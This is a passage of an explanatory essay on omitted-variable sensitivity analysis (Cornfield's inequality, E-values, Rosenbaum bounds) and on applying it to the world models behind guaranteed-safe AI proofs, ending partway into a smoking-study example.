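# Omitted-variable sensitivity analysis and the limits of safety proofs

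## Causal estimates, safety proofs and what each leaves out

Omitted-variable sensitivity analysis is a group of statistical methods that compute how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The methods do not identify the factor or correct for it, and a person has to judge whether one that strong is likely to exist. Epidemiologists and social scientists use these methods on studies of cause and effect, where the usual worry is a hidden difference between the people who got a treatment and the people who did not.

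A safety proof for an AI system has a similar weak point. It is a mathematical demonstration that the system keeps some harm rare, but it holds only relative to a description of the world that the system's builders wrote or trained. If that description lacks a route to harm, the harm can happen even though the proof is valid. It therefore seems reasonable to ask how strong the missing part would have to be to overturn the conclusion, as a statistician does with a study.

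### Confounding

Suppose that 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 do not, and that within a year 25% of the takers go into hospital, against 10% of the others. The *risk ratio* is the probability of the outcome with the treatment divided by its probability without it, here 2.5. The drug looks dangerous. Now split the same patients by whether they were frail to begin with (the numbers are an invention, chosen to make the arithmetic easy):

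| Patients | Hospital admissions, took the drug | Hospital admissions, did not | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 240 of 800 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1.0 |
| Not frail | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 1.0 |
| All | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 2.5 |

Within each group, the drug makes no difference. The 2.5 in the bottom row arises entirely because doctors prescribed the drug mostly to frail patients, who are hospitalized more often whether or not they take it. Frailty is a *confounder*, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, which makes them associated even if the treatment has no effect.

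An analyst whose records include frailty can compare patients of similar frailty and see the 1.0. If the records lack it, frailty is an *omitted variable*, one that matters to the conclusion but is absent from the analysis, and the analyst has only the bottom row. Adding another million patients would make the 2.5 more precise but would not show that it is wrong. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, treat this as a problem of identification, meaning that even a large sample may not contain the answer. To make a causal claim, the analyst has to add an assumption that the data cannot test.

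The usual assumption goes as follows. Write $W$ for whether a patient takes the drug, $Y(1)$ for what would happen to that patient with the drug, $Y(0)$ for what would happen without it, and $X$ for everything on record. The analyst assumes

$$W \perp (Y(0), Y(1)) \mid X,$$

that is, among patients with the same records, taking the drug is unrelated to how they would have fared either way. The table breaks this assumption when $X$ leaves out frailty. Many sensitivity analyses weaken it by adding an unobserved variable $U$ to the right-hand side: the comparison would be fair if only the analyst could also hold $U$ fixed.

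### The three steps of a sensitivity analysis

Nobody can measure $U$, so the analyst describes it by its strength. In the table, frailty is four times as common among takers as among non-takers (80% against 20%), and a frail patient has six times the risk of a patient who is not frail (30% against 5%). Each of those two figures is a *sensitivity parameter*: a number, not estimable from the data, that states how strong an omitted variable is assumed to be. Cinelli and colleagues motivate the whole exercise by asking how large a departure from the assumption would change a study's main results, and how plausible such a departure is. The procedure has three steps:

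1. Choose a measure of departure from the assumption.
2. Compute the *critical strength*, the least strength of an omitted variable at which the conclusion fails.
3. Judge whether an omitted variable of that strength is plausible.

An analyst who has only the bottom row may suspect that frailty explains the observed risk ratio of 2.5. Suppose that frail patients have six times the risk and make up 20% of the non-takers. If 40% of the takers were frail, a drug with no effect would show a risk ratio of 1.5. At 60% it would show 2.0. It would reach 2.5 only at 80%, so with the other figures fixed, the critical strength is a fourfold imbalance in frailty. Whether doctors prescribe that unevenly is a question for people who know the doctors. Scientists used an argument of this kind in the 1950s dispute over smoking and lung cancer.

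Cinelli and colleagues call this judgment one of the most challenging aspects of a sensitivity analysis. They also observe that applied researchers have been slow to adopt the methods, despite a general consensus that they should. The critical strength is still useful when the judgment is rough, because it replaces a vague worry ("there might be something we missed") with a claim that a critic can attack or defend.

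### What a safety proof proves

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known general account of safety proofs for AI. It is a position paper by seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It defines a system as *guaranteed safe* if it has a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce this guarantee. A *world model* describes the environment mathematically, including what would happen if the AI produced a given output. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may establish that a violation never happens, or it may put an upper bound on the probability of one.

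The rest of this section uses an invented example, software that reads a diabetic patient's blood sugar and recommends insulin doses. Too much insulin drives blood sugar dangerously low, which can cause seizures or death. The developers prove that, in their world model, the software causes severe low blood sugar with probability at most one in a million over 1,000 doses (a little under a year at three doses a day). The closest case that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss is a diagnostic agent, for which they propose a world model that combines a model of the human body with a model of environmental factors.

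In the formal definition, a policy $\pi$ (here, the dosing software) uses the history of observations and actions to choose the next action. A world model $m$ takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification $\psi$ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. For the insulin software, $\psi(\pi, m)$ is the largest probability that $m$ allows of a severe low within 1,000 doses, and the permissible range runs from 0 to 0.000001. This number reflects the real patient only in so far as $m$ describes that patient correctly.

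Dalrymple and colleagues know this, so their definition includes a condition on $m$. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate them, allowing for more than can really happen so that any error is on the safe side. But whoever builds the model has to meet this condition, because the verifier takes $m$ as an input and cannot check that it is complete.

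Say the insulin model tracks blood sugar, the insulin still active in the body and the food the patient enters, and assumes that the patient injects each recommended dose once. In reality a distracted patient injects, puts the phone down, picks it up ten minutes later, finds the recommendation still on the screen and injects again. This is an *unmodelled pathway*: a causal route from the system's output to harm that its world model does not contain. The developers' theorem is still true. (Omissions come in more than one kind, and a missing pathway is a different fault from a missing fact about the patient's body.)

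### Doubt about the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty assigns probabilities to the alternatives, for instance to each possible strength of a patient's response to insulin. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, lists the alternatives without probabilities, and the verifier has to prove that the specification holds for every one. They recommend something like the Knightian treatment for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly. The modeller specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

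The developers could deal with the second injection by adding "injects twice" to the set of things a patient may do, so that the verifier must find the doses safe even if that happens. But if a patient may double any dose at any time, the software could be left with very few doses it can prove safe. The change also helps only with behaviour that somebody thought of. A set of models gives no protection against a pathway missing from all of them, and a probability distribution over models gives no weight to a model that nobody included.

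Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model adequately. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must inhabit a world predictable enough to model, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, so that "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". The last reply seems right, and making assumptions explicit is an advantage over testing. The paper's example against relying on tests is that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, so an earlier safety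 record would no longer hold. A proof whose world model left out that reaction would fail for the same reason, though a reader of the model could at least notice the omission. But making assumptions explicit does not measure how much a particular proof depends on any one of them.

A footnote in the paper comes closest to such a measure. Suppose that a verifier has proved a specification over $n$ steps, and that there is reason to believe the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Then, Dalrymple and colleagues say, one should believe that the system will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

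$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For the insulin software, with $n$ = 1,000 doses and a model that is wrong on one dose in a million, $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is about 0.999. Model error alone could then contribute a failure probability of about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the figure the developers proved. To reduce that contribution to one in a million, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about one in a billion. The formula is pessimistic because it counts every model error as a harm, and most errors in a blood-sugar model would hurt nobody. Still, $\varepsilon$ is effectively a sensitivity parameter, because it measures how wrong the model might be and cannot be estimated from within the model.

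Engineers now mostly learn world models from data. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that uncertainty bounds, causal dependencies and operating assumptions are often not part of the learned model, although safety assurance needs all of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, distinguish a model good enough for its task from one good enough for safety. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable that decides which action is safe. For example, a blood-sugar model could forecast most readings well without recording whether the patient drank alcohol last night. The survey adds that a planner searching for the best action can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. These observations concern learned models in general. Dalrymple and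 colleagues rank a trained black-box simulator near the bottom of their scale, well below causal models that human experts have fully audited. Audited models should omit less, but nobody has shown that they omit nothing.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a backstop for this, a monitor that would compare the world with the model's predictions while the system runs and hand control to a simpler, trustworthy backup at signs of a mismatch. For the insulin software, the monitor would check for blood sugar falling faster than predicted. It could detect a second injection only after the extra insulin had started to act.

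### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The main funded effort behind these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple set up at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to show frontier AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" that lets through only verified outputs. The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025 ARIA stopped the strand that would have spent £18 million on specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the needed skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking proofs.

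ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications (software that controls physical processes, as in an insulin pump) and turned to cybersecurity, where it now funds eight projects with £22 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Existing cyber-physical projects continue to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann has taken over as programme director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives a further reason for the move to cybersecurity: timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027.

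The new thesis keeps the ambitions for world models. Ammann still wants a framework that handles both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and she lists medical-device controllers among the possible applications. One of her example specifications is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, which is a causal comparison much like the drug study's. She also expects that as AI takes over the work of proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit. In the current funding call on its *Safeguarded AI* pages, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs under clearly stated threat models and assumptions, and a separate team will attack each verified system.

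### Treating a proof like a study

The drug study assumes that no confounder is missing, and the insulin proof assumes that its world model omits no pathway to severe low blood sugar. Each derives a number validly from its assumption, but the derivation can't show that the assumption is true. To apply the three steps to the proof, someone would first need a measure of how strong a missing pathway is, perhaps how often patients inject twice and how often a double dose leads to a severe low. They would then compute how large those figures must be for the true probability of harm to exceed one in a million. Finally, someone who knows diabetic patients would have to judge whether figures that large are plausible.

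No published work appears to have used the sensitivity parameters of causal inference in a guaranteed safe AI proof. The transfer is therefore an open proposal, and each of the three steps could fail in a different way.

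## How strong a hidden cause must be: Cornfield's inequality and the E-value

The dispute over smoking and lung cancer produced the first formula for a critical strength. In the early 1950s, the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill questioned about 1,500 hospital patients with lung cancer and a similar number with other illnesses. They found more cigarette smokers, and more heavy smokers, among the cancer patients. Other teams repeated the finding many times. A few prominent statisticians still refused to conclude that smoking caused the disease, because all of these studies could have the same flaw.

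### Fisher's common cause

The best-known sceptic of the claim that smoking causes lung cancer was Ronald Fisher, in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958). He argued from the theory of randomized experiments, much of which he had developed. If two things go together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. Assigning the treatment at random rules out the last two possibilities, because only chance decides who gets it. But nobody could forbid a thousand teenagers to smoke and compel another thousand to smoke thirty cigarettes a day, so all three explanations remained possible.

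Fisher took seriously even the possibility that developing lung cancer leads people to smoke. The disease takes years to develop, and he speculated that slight chronic inflammation during that time might lead people to smoke for comfort. He thought a common cause was more likely, and the obvious candidate was genotype. Perhaps the same genes disposed people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. He did not claim to have proved this, and he asked for research on it.

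*Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) reports Fisher's data on twins, who had distinctly different smoking habits in 51% of fraternal pairs but only 24% of identical pairs. This is decent evidence that genes influence smoking. But a common cause must also influence the disease, and the twin data don't show whether genes do.

Fisher's argument works equally well against any study without randomization, however strong the association is. Ding and VanderWeele (2014) describe the 1959 reply, in which Cornfield and his colleagues asked how strong the hidden common cause would have to be to explain the association, rather than dismissing observational studies.

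### Cornfield's inequality

The American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors replied in a 40-page review of the evidence on smoking and lung cancer. According to Zwahlen (2009), *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, they took the objections one by one, and the hardest to answer was that an unmeasured characteristic "X" explained the link. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers about sixty times. Cornfield and his co-authors proved that if smoking has no effect and X alone produces the ninefold risk, X must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

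Their proof, which Schield reprints, needs only school algebra. Suppose that smoking does nothing. People who have X get lung cancer at rate $r_1$ and people who lack it at the lower rate $r_2$, whether or not they smoke. A share $p_1$ of smokers and a smaller share $p_2$ of non-smokers have X. The rates among smokers and non-smokers are then

$$R_1 = p_1 r_1 + (1-p_1)\,r_2, \qquad R_2 = p_2 r_1 + (1-p_2)\,r_2.$$

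Write $R$ for the observed risk ratio $R_1/R_2$. Substituting the two expressions into $R_1 = R \cdot R_2$ and dividing by $p_2 r_1$ gives

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = R + \frac{r_2}{p_2 r_1}\Big[R(1-p_2) - (1-p_1)\Big].$$

The bracket is positive because $R$ is greater than 1 and X is rarer among non-smokers, which makes $1-p_2$ larger than $1-p_1$. So $p_1/p_2$ is greater than $R$, unless nobody without X gets lung cancer ($r_2 = 0$), in which case the two are equal. This is *Cornfield's inequality*.

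When $R = 9$, the inequality implies that at most one non-smoker in nine can have X, because the share of smokers with X cannot exceed 100%. For heavy smokers, whose risk is sixty times that of non-smokers, the limit is one non-smoker in sixty. To explain that risk, Fisher's gene would have to be at least sixty times as common in heavy smokers as in non-smokers.

The statistician James Schlesselman later added a companion condition on the link between X and lung cancer. The smokers' rate cannot exceed $r_1$ and the non-smokers' rate cannot be lower than $r_2$, so $r_1/r_2$ must also be at least $R$. X would therefore have to raise the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold. In the invented drug study, where the risk ratio was 2.5, frailty meets both conditions because it was four times as common among takers as among non-takers and raised the risk sixfold.

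Neither condition shows that X does not exist. Cornfield and his co-authors had to add a judgment, arguing that nobody had suggested a candidate that strong and that finding one looked very unlikely. Later writers have added that a factor so strongly tied to both smoking and lung cancer would probably have been noticed before smoking was. Schield compares Fisher's twin figures, a ratio of about two, with the required nine, but the two ratios measure different things, as Schield partly concedes in a note. The twin figures measure how often twins differ in their habits, while the nine compares the prevalence of a gene in smokers and non-smokers. Still, the burden of proof had shifted, because anyone who proposed a hidden cause now had to propose one of a stated strength. According to Schield, Fisher never replied.

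The choice of scale matters. Cornfield and his co-authors used ratios and dismissed differences, whereas Schield thinks differences extremely useful. The same algebra gives

$$R_1 - R_2 = (r_1 - r_2)(p_1 - p_2),$$

and since $p_1 - p_2$ is at most 1, X must raise the risk by at least as many percentage points as smoking appears to. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.9% of smokers and 0.1% of non-smokers get the disease. On the difference scale X has only to raise the risk by 0.8 points, which sounds like very little. On the ratio scale it has to raise it ninefold. When the harm is rare, a critical strength can look trivial or enormous depending on the scale.

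Schield quotes the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, who observed in 2009 that respect for large risk ratios had turned into a rule that only those above 3 are credible. The 1959 argument does not support this rule. When a risk ratio is small, it is easier to think of confounders strong enough to explain the association, but that does not mean that one of them is present.

### The bounding factor

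Cornfield's inequality sets a separate minimum for each link, but a confounder that barely meets both is far too weak to explain the association. A prevalence ratio of nine is enough only if nobody gets lung cancer without the hidden cause. If the link to the disease is weaker than that, the link to smoking has to be stronger. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, worked out the exact trade-off. They also extended the result from a confounder that a person either has or lacks to one with any number of levels, or to several variables together.

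Two numbers describe its strength, both computed among people who are alike on everything the study measured:

- $a$ is the largest factor by which any level of the confounder is more common among the exposed (here, the smokers) than among the unexposed.
- $b$ is the largest factor by which the risk of the outcome differs between two levels of the confounder, with exposure held fixed.

How large a risk ratio can such a confounder produce when the exposure does nothing? Let $r$ be the risk at the safest level of the confounder. The risk at the most dangerous level is then at most $br$, and everybody else's is somewhere in between. A group with such a mixture has the same average risk as a simpler group in which a share $w$ of people have risk $br$ and the rest have risk $r$. Write $w_1$ for that share among the exposed and $w_0$ among the unexposed. The observed risk ratio is

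$$\frac{w_1 b + (1-w_1)}{w_0 b + (1-w_0)} = \frac{1+(b-1)w_1}{1+(b-1)w_0}.$$

No level of the confounder is more than $a$ times as common among the exposed, so $w_1$ is at most $a\,w_0$. The ratio is largest when $w_0$ is as small as this allows, which is $w_1/a$. With that substitution the ratio rises as $w_1$ rises, and $w_1$ can't exceed 1. Setting $w_1 = 1$ and $w_0 = 1/a$ gives

$$\frac{b}{1+(b-1)/a} = \frac{ab}{a+b-1}.$$

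Ding and VanderWeele call $ab/(a+b-1)$ the *bounding factor*. The worst case is a binary confounder present in all of the exposed and a fraction $1/a$ of the unexposed. Ding and VanderWeele also prove that when the exposure has a real effect, the true risk ratio is still at least the observed one divided by the bounding factor.

The bounding factor is always smaller than both $a$ and $b$, often much smaller. A confounder that is twice as common among the exposed and doubles the risk can produce a risk ratio of at most 4/3. In the drug study, $a$ = 4 and $b$ = 6 give a bounding factor of 24/9, about 2.67. Frailty produced a risk ratio of 2.5 because only 80% of the takers were frail. If all of the takers and 25% of the others had been frail, the risk ratio would have been 2.67.

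Solving for $b$ shows how strongly the confounder must affect the outcome for each value of $a$:

$$b \ge \frac{R\,(a-1)}{a-R}.$$

| $a$ (link to exposure) | Least $b$ that explains away a risk ratio of 2.5 | Least $b$ that explains away a risk ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | none is enough |
| 4 | 5 | none is enough |
| 10 | 3 | 81 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 15.5 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 10.8 |

As one link grows without limit, the minimum strength required of the other falls towards the observed risk ratio. This limit gives Cornfield's lower bounds. When both links are finite, each must be stronger than the observed risk ratio.

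### The E-value

A whole curve of pairs is awkward to print in an abstract. To reduce it to one number, set the two links equal. If $a = b = E$, the confounder just explains away the risk ratio when

$$\frac{E^2}{2E-1} = R, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad E^2 - 2RE + R = 0,$$

and the larger root is

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

VanderWeele and Ding named this number the *E-value* in a 2017 paper. It is the critical strength on the risk-ratio scale when the confounder is equally strongly associated with exposure and outcome. For the drug study it is $2.5 + \sqrt{2.5 \times 1.5}$, or 4.44. For a risk ratio of 9 it is $9 + \sqrt{72}$, about 17.5, nearly twice Cornfield's floor. If the exposure appears protective, the analyst first takes the reciprocal, so a risk ratio of 0.5 becomes 2.

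If the two links are unequal, at least one of them must still reach the E-value for the confounder to explain away the association, but that is not enough. Ding and VanderWeele give the example of a risk ratio of 3, for which the E-value is 5.45. A confounder with $a$ = 5.5 and $b$ = 3.1 has one link above 5.45 and both above 3, yet its bounding factor is only 2.24. Anyone assessing a particular confounder should use the formula with both numbers.

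The method also covers conclusions other than "there is no effect". For these, $R$ becomes the observed risk ratio divided by the true risk ratio that would change the conclusion. For example, a hidden cause can account for the difference between an observed ratio of 2.5 and a true ratio of 1.5 only if at least one of its links reaches 2.72. This matters for safety proofs because their conclusions concern a stated limit on harm.

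Ding and VanderWeele applied their formulas to a large American study by Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn, which found a risk ratio of 10.73 for smoking and lung cancer, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.02 to 14.36. By Cornfield's inequality, a common genetic cause would need both links to be at least 10.73. If both are exactly 10.73, the bounding factor is 5.63, and a risk ratio of at least 1.91 remains that the gene cannot account for. The E-value is 20.95, so Fisher's genetic explanation looks even less plausible than it did in 1959. To allow for chance, an analyst computes a second E-value from the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. Here that end is 8.02, which gives an E-value of 15.52.

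Peña (2021), in *Simple Yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding*, reports Arvid Sjölander's finding that the bounds of Ding and VanderWeele are not always attainable. For some choices of $a$ and $b$, no confounder compatible with the data would make the true risk ratio as low as the bound. This doesn't undermine the E-value, because Sjölander also showed that a true risk ratio of 1 is attainable whenever the bound equals 1.

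In Peña's method, the analyst specifies only the highest and lowest probability of the outcome in any subgroup, not the link between confounder and exposure. This is simpler, but because that link could be arbitrarily strong, his interval always includes "no effect". For smoking and death from any cause, where the observed risk ratio was 1.28, the narrowest interval the method can return runs from 1.00 to 1.28. In his simulations, Ding and VanderWeele's bounds were usually tighter than his.

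### "Without assumptions"

The title *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* invites suspicion, and Ding and VanderWeele spend part of their introduction narrowing it. Compare two statements about the drug study:

- To explain away the risk ratio of 2.5, the hidden confounders must satisfy $ab/(a+b-1) \ge 2.5$.
- The hidden confounders have $a$ and $b$ of at most 2, so the true risk ratio is at least 1.9.

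The inequality in the first statement is a theorem that holds for any kind and number of confounders, however they interact with the exposure. The second statement assumes that $a$ and $b$ are at most 2, and the data contain no evidence for that assumption. Each entry in a table of "corrected" risk ratios is a statement of the second kind, based on one assumed pair of strengths.

The theorem covers only unmeasured confounding, not measurement error or biased selection of participants, and its causal interpretation depends on the usual potential-outcomes framework. Within those limits it's an unusually clean result, and a safety proof could use one like it. For the insulin software of the previous section, the corresponding theorem would start "for the true probability of a severe low to exceed one in a million, second injections must be at least this frequent and this dangerous". Proving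 it wouldn't require knowing how often patients actually inject twice.

An E-value of 4.44 means that a confounder would need a strength of at least 4.44 to explain away the observed association. Showing that no such confounder exists takes further evidence. Readers of a medical paper generally want to know whether the drug is dangerous, so they can easily assume there is no such confounder without noticing that the E-value doesn't show this.

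### The dispute over E-values

In 2019 John Ioannidis, Yuan Jin Tan and Manuel Blum criticized the E-value in *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies*, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. VanderWeele, Maya Mathur and Ding replied in the same journal with *Correcting Misinterpretations of the E-Value*. The two groups disagree less about the mathematics than about how people use the E-value.

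The E-value is easy to misinterpret because it depends only on the risk ratio. Two studies that both find a risk ratio of 2.5 get the same E-value, 4.44, even if one adjusted for fifty patient characteristics and the other only for age. A remaining confounder of that strength is far less likely in the first study, but the E-value does not reflect this. It restates the risk ratio on a more useful scale, so it adds no evidence of its own.

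Blum, Tan and Ioannidis then looked at practice, in a survey of 87 articles that had reported E-values. The survey's main figures appear in a reply by VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*:

- Only 34 of the 87 articles named a specific variable that might be confounding the result and was unaccounted for.
- 33 gave an E-value for the estimate alone and none for the confidence interval.
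- Where researchers judged confounding unlikely to affect their results, the median E-value for the confidence interval was 1.49. Where they judged it likely, it was 1.28.

I think the last pair of figures is the most damaging. An E-value of 1.49 corresponds to a confidence limit of about 1.12. A confounder that was 1.5 times as common among the exposed and raised the risk by half would be enough to make the interval include the null. VanderWeele and Mathur call the difference between the two medians encouraging, though they note that nobody tested it formally. They are more troubled that at least a quarter of the studies in the "unlikely" group had an E-value of 1 for the interval, which means that the interval included the null even before accounting for confounding.

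VanderWeele and Mathur concede most of the rest. They accept that the E-value can be misused, that it has no meaning apart from its context, and that researchers may be reporting it selectively, when it is large. The E-values in the survey do look somewhat larger than those in another paper, which computed them for whole fields of research whether or not the original researchers had reported any. VanderWeele and Mathur want journals to require some sensitivity analysis in every observational study meant to support a causal claim, so that researchers can't leave it out when the result is unfavorable.

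The main defence of E-values comes from the survey's comparison group, 69 papers from the same journals that had not used them. Of these, 52 apparently did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all, whereas even a badly interpreted E-value gives readers a number they can dispute. I find this a persuasive reason to report E-values, but not a reason to call the results "robust", as papers that report them so often do.

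VanderWeele and Mathur recommend that researchers report the E-value for the confidence interval as well as the estimate, discuss which unmeasured confounders there might be, and compare the E-value with associations that somebody has measured, either in earlier studies or among the study's own variables. (The comparison with measured variables is *benchmarking*, which has difficulties of its own.)

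### No universal cut-off

Whether an E-value of 4.44 is large depends on the exposure, the outcome, and what the researchers have already adjusted for, so VanderWeele and Mathur decline to give a threshold. In the drug study, 4.44 is not reassuring, because doctors prescribe the drug mainly to frail patients and frailty alone explains the whole association. In a study that had recorded frailty, age, kidney function and previous admissions, 4.44 might be hard for a hidden cause to reach.

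The number of missing confounders matters too. The theorem covers several at once, provided that $a$ and $b$ describe their joint associations. But people tend to picture one factor when they judge an E-value, and several weak confounders can be strong together. Suppose four unrelated confounders are each present in all the exposed and half of the unexposed, and each doubles the risk. Each produces a risk ratio of 4/3 by itself. If the risks multiply, the four together produce $(4/3)^4$, or about 3.2, which is more than enough to explain away 2.5. Yet each one's risk ratios with the exposure and the outcome are only 2, well below the E-value of 4.44. By the same arithmetic, eight such confounders would explain away a ninefold risk, though it would be odd for all eight to be associated with the exposure in this way.

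VanderWeele and Mathur also accept that a large E-value provides little evidence of causation if several confounders are unmeasured. If three or four important ones are known to be missing, they write, the researchers are probably using the wrong data. They think the method is most helpful when only one known confounder is missing, or when the researchers have adjusted for everything known and worry about something unknown.

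Adjusting for a long list of variables does not always mean that the remaining confounding is weak. Barrette, Higuera and Wherry (2024) point out in *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification* that researchers who have balanced two groups on everything they measured may assume that the groups are also balanced on what they didn't measure. Nobody can test that assumption, and it has failed in realistic data. Adjusting for a variable that affects only the treatment can even enlarge the bias from a hidden confounder, as Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*.

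### Recent use

By 2025, Inoue and colleagues were teaching the E-value as one of two common statistics for sensitivity analysis. Papers from 2026 include both good and bad uses of it, but a handful of papers is too few to establish how common either is.

Some researchers follow the advice to report an E-value for the confidence limit and still conclude that their findings are robust. *Association between potentially inappropriate medications and 30-day outcomes among hospitalized older adults* (May 2026) reports E-values of 3.08 for critically ill patients and 2.12 for unsuitable use of a class of stomach-acid drugs, with 1.54 and 1.16 for the confidence limits. It concludes that these figures collectively support the robustness of the findings. But 1.16 is very low, and in elderly hospital patients, whose doctors choose drugs according to how ill they are, it would be surprising if no unmeasured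 factor were that strong. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index and the risk of preeclampsia* (April 2026) calls an E-value of 1.73 "moderately robust", though it corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.2.

Other researchers are more careful. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes* (June 2026) pools studies of a group of diabetes drugs and reports a hazard ratio of 0.85, which gives an E-value of 1.63, or 1.16 for the confidence limit. It calls the robustness of the limit only modest and warns against reading the E-value as evidence of causality. *Clinical effects of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonist in type 2 diabetes* (March 2026), on the same group of drugs, also lists its modest E-values as a limitation, but adds that other studies of these drugs have reported similar ones. That comparison doesn't help,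 because studies that all have an E-value of 1.6 and omit the same confounder could all be wrong together. Fisher made this complaint about the nineteen investigations that agreed with Doll and Hill.

The 2024 review *Associations of cannabis use, tobacco use, and incident anxiety, mood and psychotic disorders* takes a more promising approach. It computes E-values, noting that no cut-offs exist for them, and adds a "confounder matrix". To build the matrix, experts first agreed which factors a study of the question has to adjust for, and the researchers then recorded which studies had done so. The matrix shows which confounders are missing, and the E-value shows how strong they would have to be to explain away the association. The matrix includes only confounders that the experts could name.

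## Rosenbaum bounds: limiting how far treatment departs from chance

The E-value starts from an estimated risk ratio. The method that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum described in 1987 starts instead from how people come to receive a treatment. In a randomized experiment, chance determines who is treated. In any other study something else has an influence, and Rosenbaum's method limits that influence with a single number, Γ (gamma). The analyst raises Γ until the study's conclusion no longer holds.

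The method suits matched studies, which pair each treated person with an untreated one who has the same recorded characteristics. Rosenbaum (2012), in *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study*, discusses a study of 344 women with ovarian cancer who got chemotherapy from gynecologic oncologists. Jeffrey Silber and colleagues paired each of them with a similar patient of a medical oncologist, matching on 36 characteristics such as cancer stage, age and other illnesses. The medical oncologists' patients got about four more weeks of chemotherapy over five years. They lived no longer, and they had side effects in 16.2 weeks, compared with 8.9 for the gynecologic oncologists' patients.

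The seven-page article drew eleven pages of published discussion, nearly all of it about differences that the data did not record, such as how much tumour the surgeon had left behind. No one expressed continued concern about the 36 characteristics. Rosenbaum was disappointed that so little of the argument used data. With Γ, the critics could at least have stated how large the missing difference had to be.

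### Two people, one treatment

Take two people with the same records, and write $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for their probabilities of getting the treatment. The *odds* of treatment are the probability of getting it divided by the probability of not getting it. If the records contain everything that matters, the two people have the same odds. Γ is the largest factor by which hidden differences may drive their odds apart:

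$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_2/(1-\pi_2)} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

Write $\omega$ for the ratio in the middle. In a matched pair, exactly one of the two got the treatment, and the chance that it was the first person is

$$\frac{\pi_1(1-\pi_2)}{\pi_1(1-\pi_2)+\pi_2(1-\pi_1)} = \frac{\omega}{1+\omega}.$$

This chance rises with $\omega$, so it lies between $1/(1+\Gamma)$ and $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$. At Γ = 1 it is one half, as in a randomized experiment. At Γ = 2 it can be anywhere from one third to two thirds, and at Γ = 6 anywhere from one seventh to six sevenths.

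As with the E-value, the hidden difference can be a single factor, such as a gene, or several combined, such as a dozen habits. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (Hasegawa and Small, 2018) reviews an equivalent version in which each person has a hidden score $u$ between 0 and 1. The log odds that the first person in a pair is the treated one are $\gamma(u_1-u_2)$, and $\Gamma = e^{\gamma}$.

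### Hammond's heavy smokers

The standard example is a study by Cuyler Hammond, whose earlier work with Daniel Horn produced the risk ratio of 10.73. In 1964 he published data on 36,975 pairs, each consisting of a heavy smoker and a similar non-smoker. In 122 pairs, exactly one person died of lung cancer. The smoker died in 110 of these and the non-smoker in 12.

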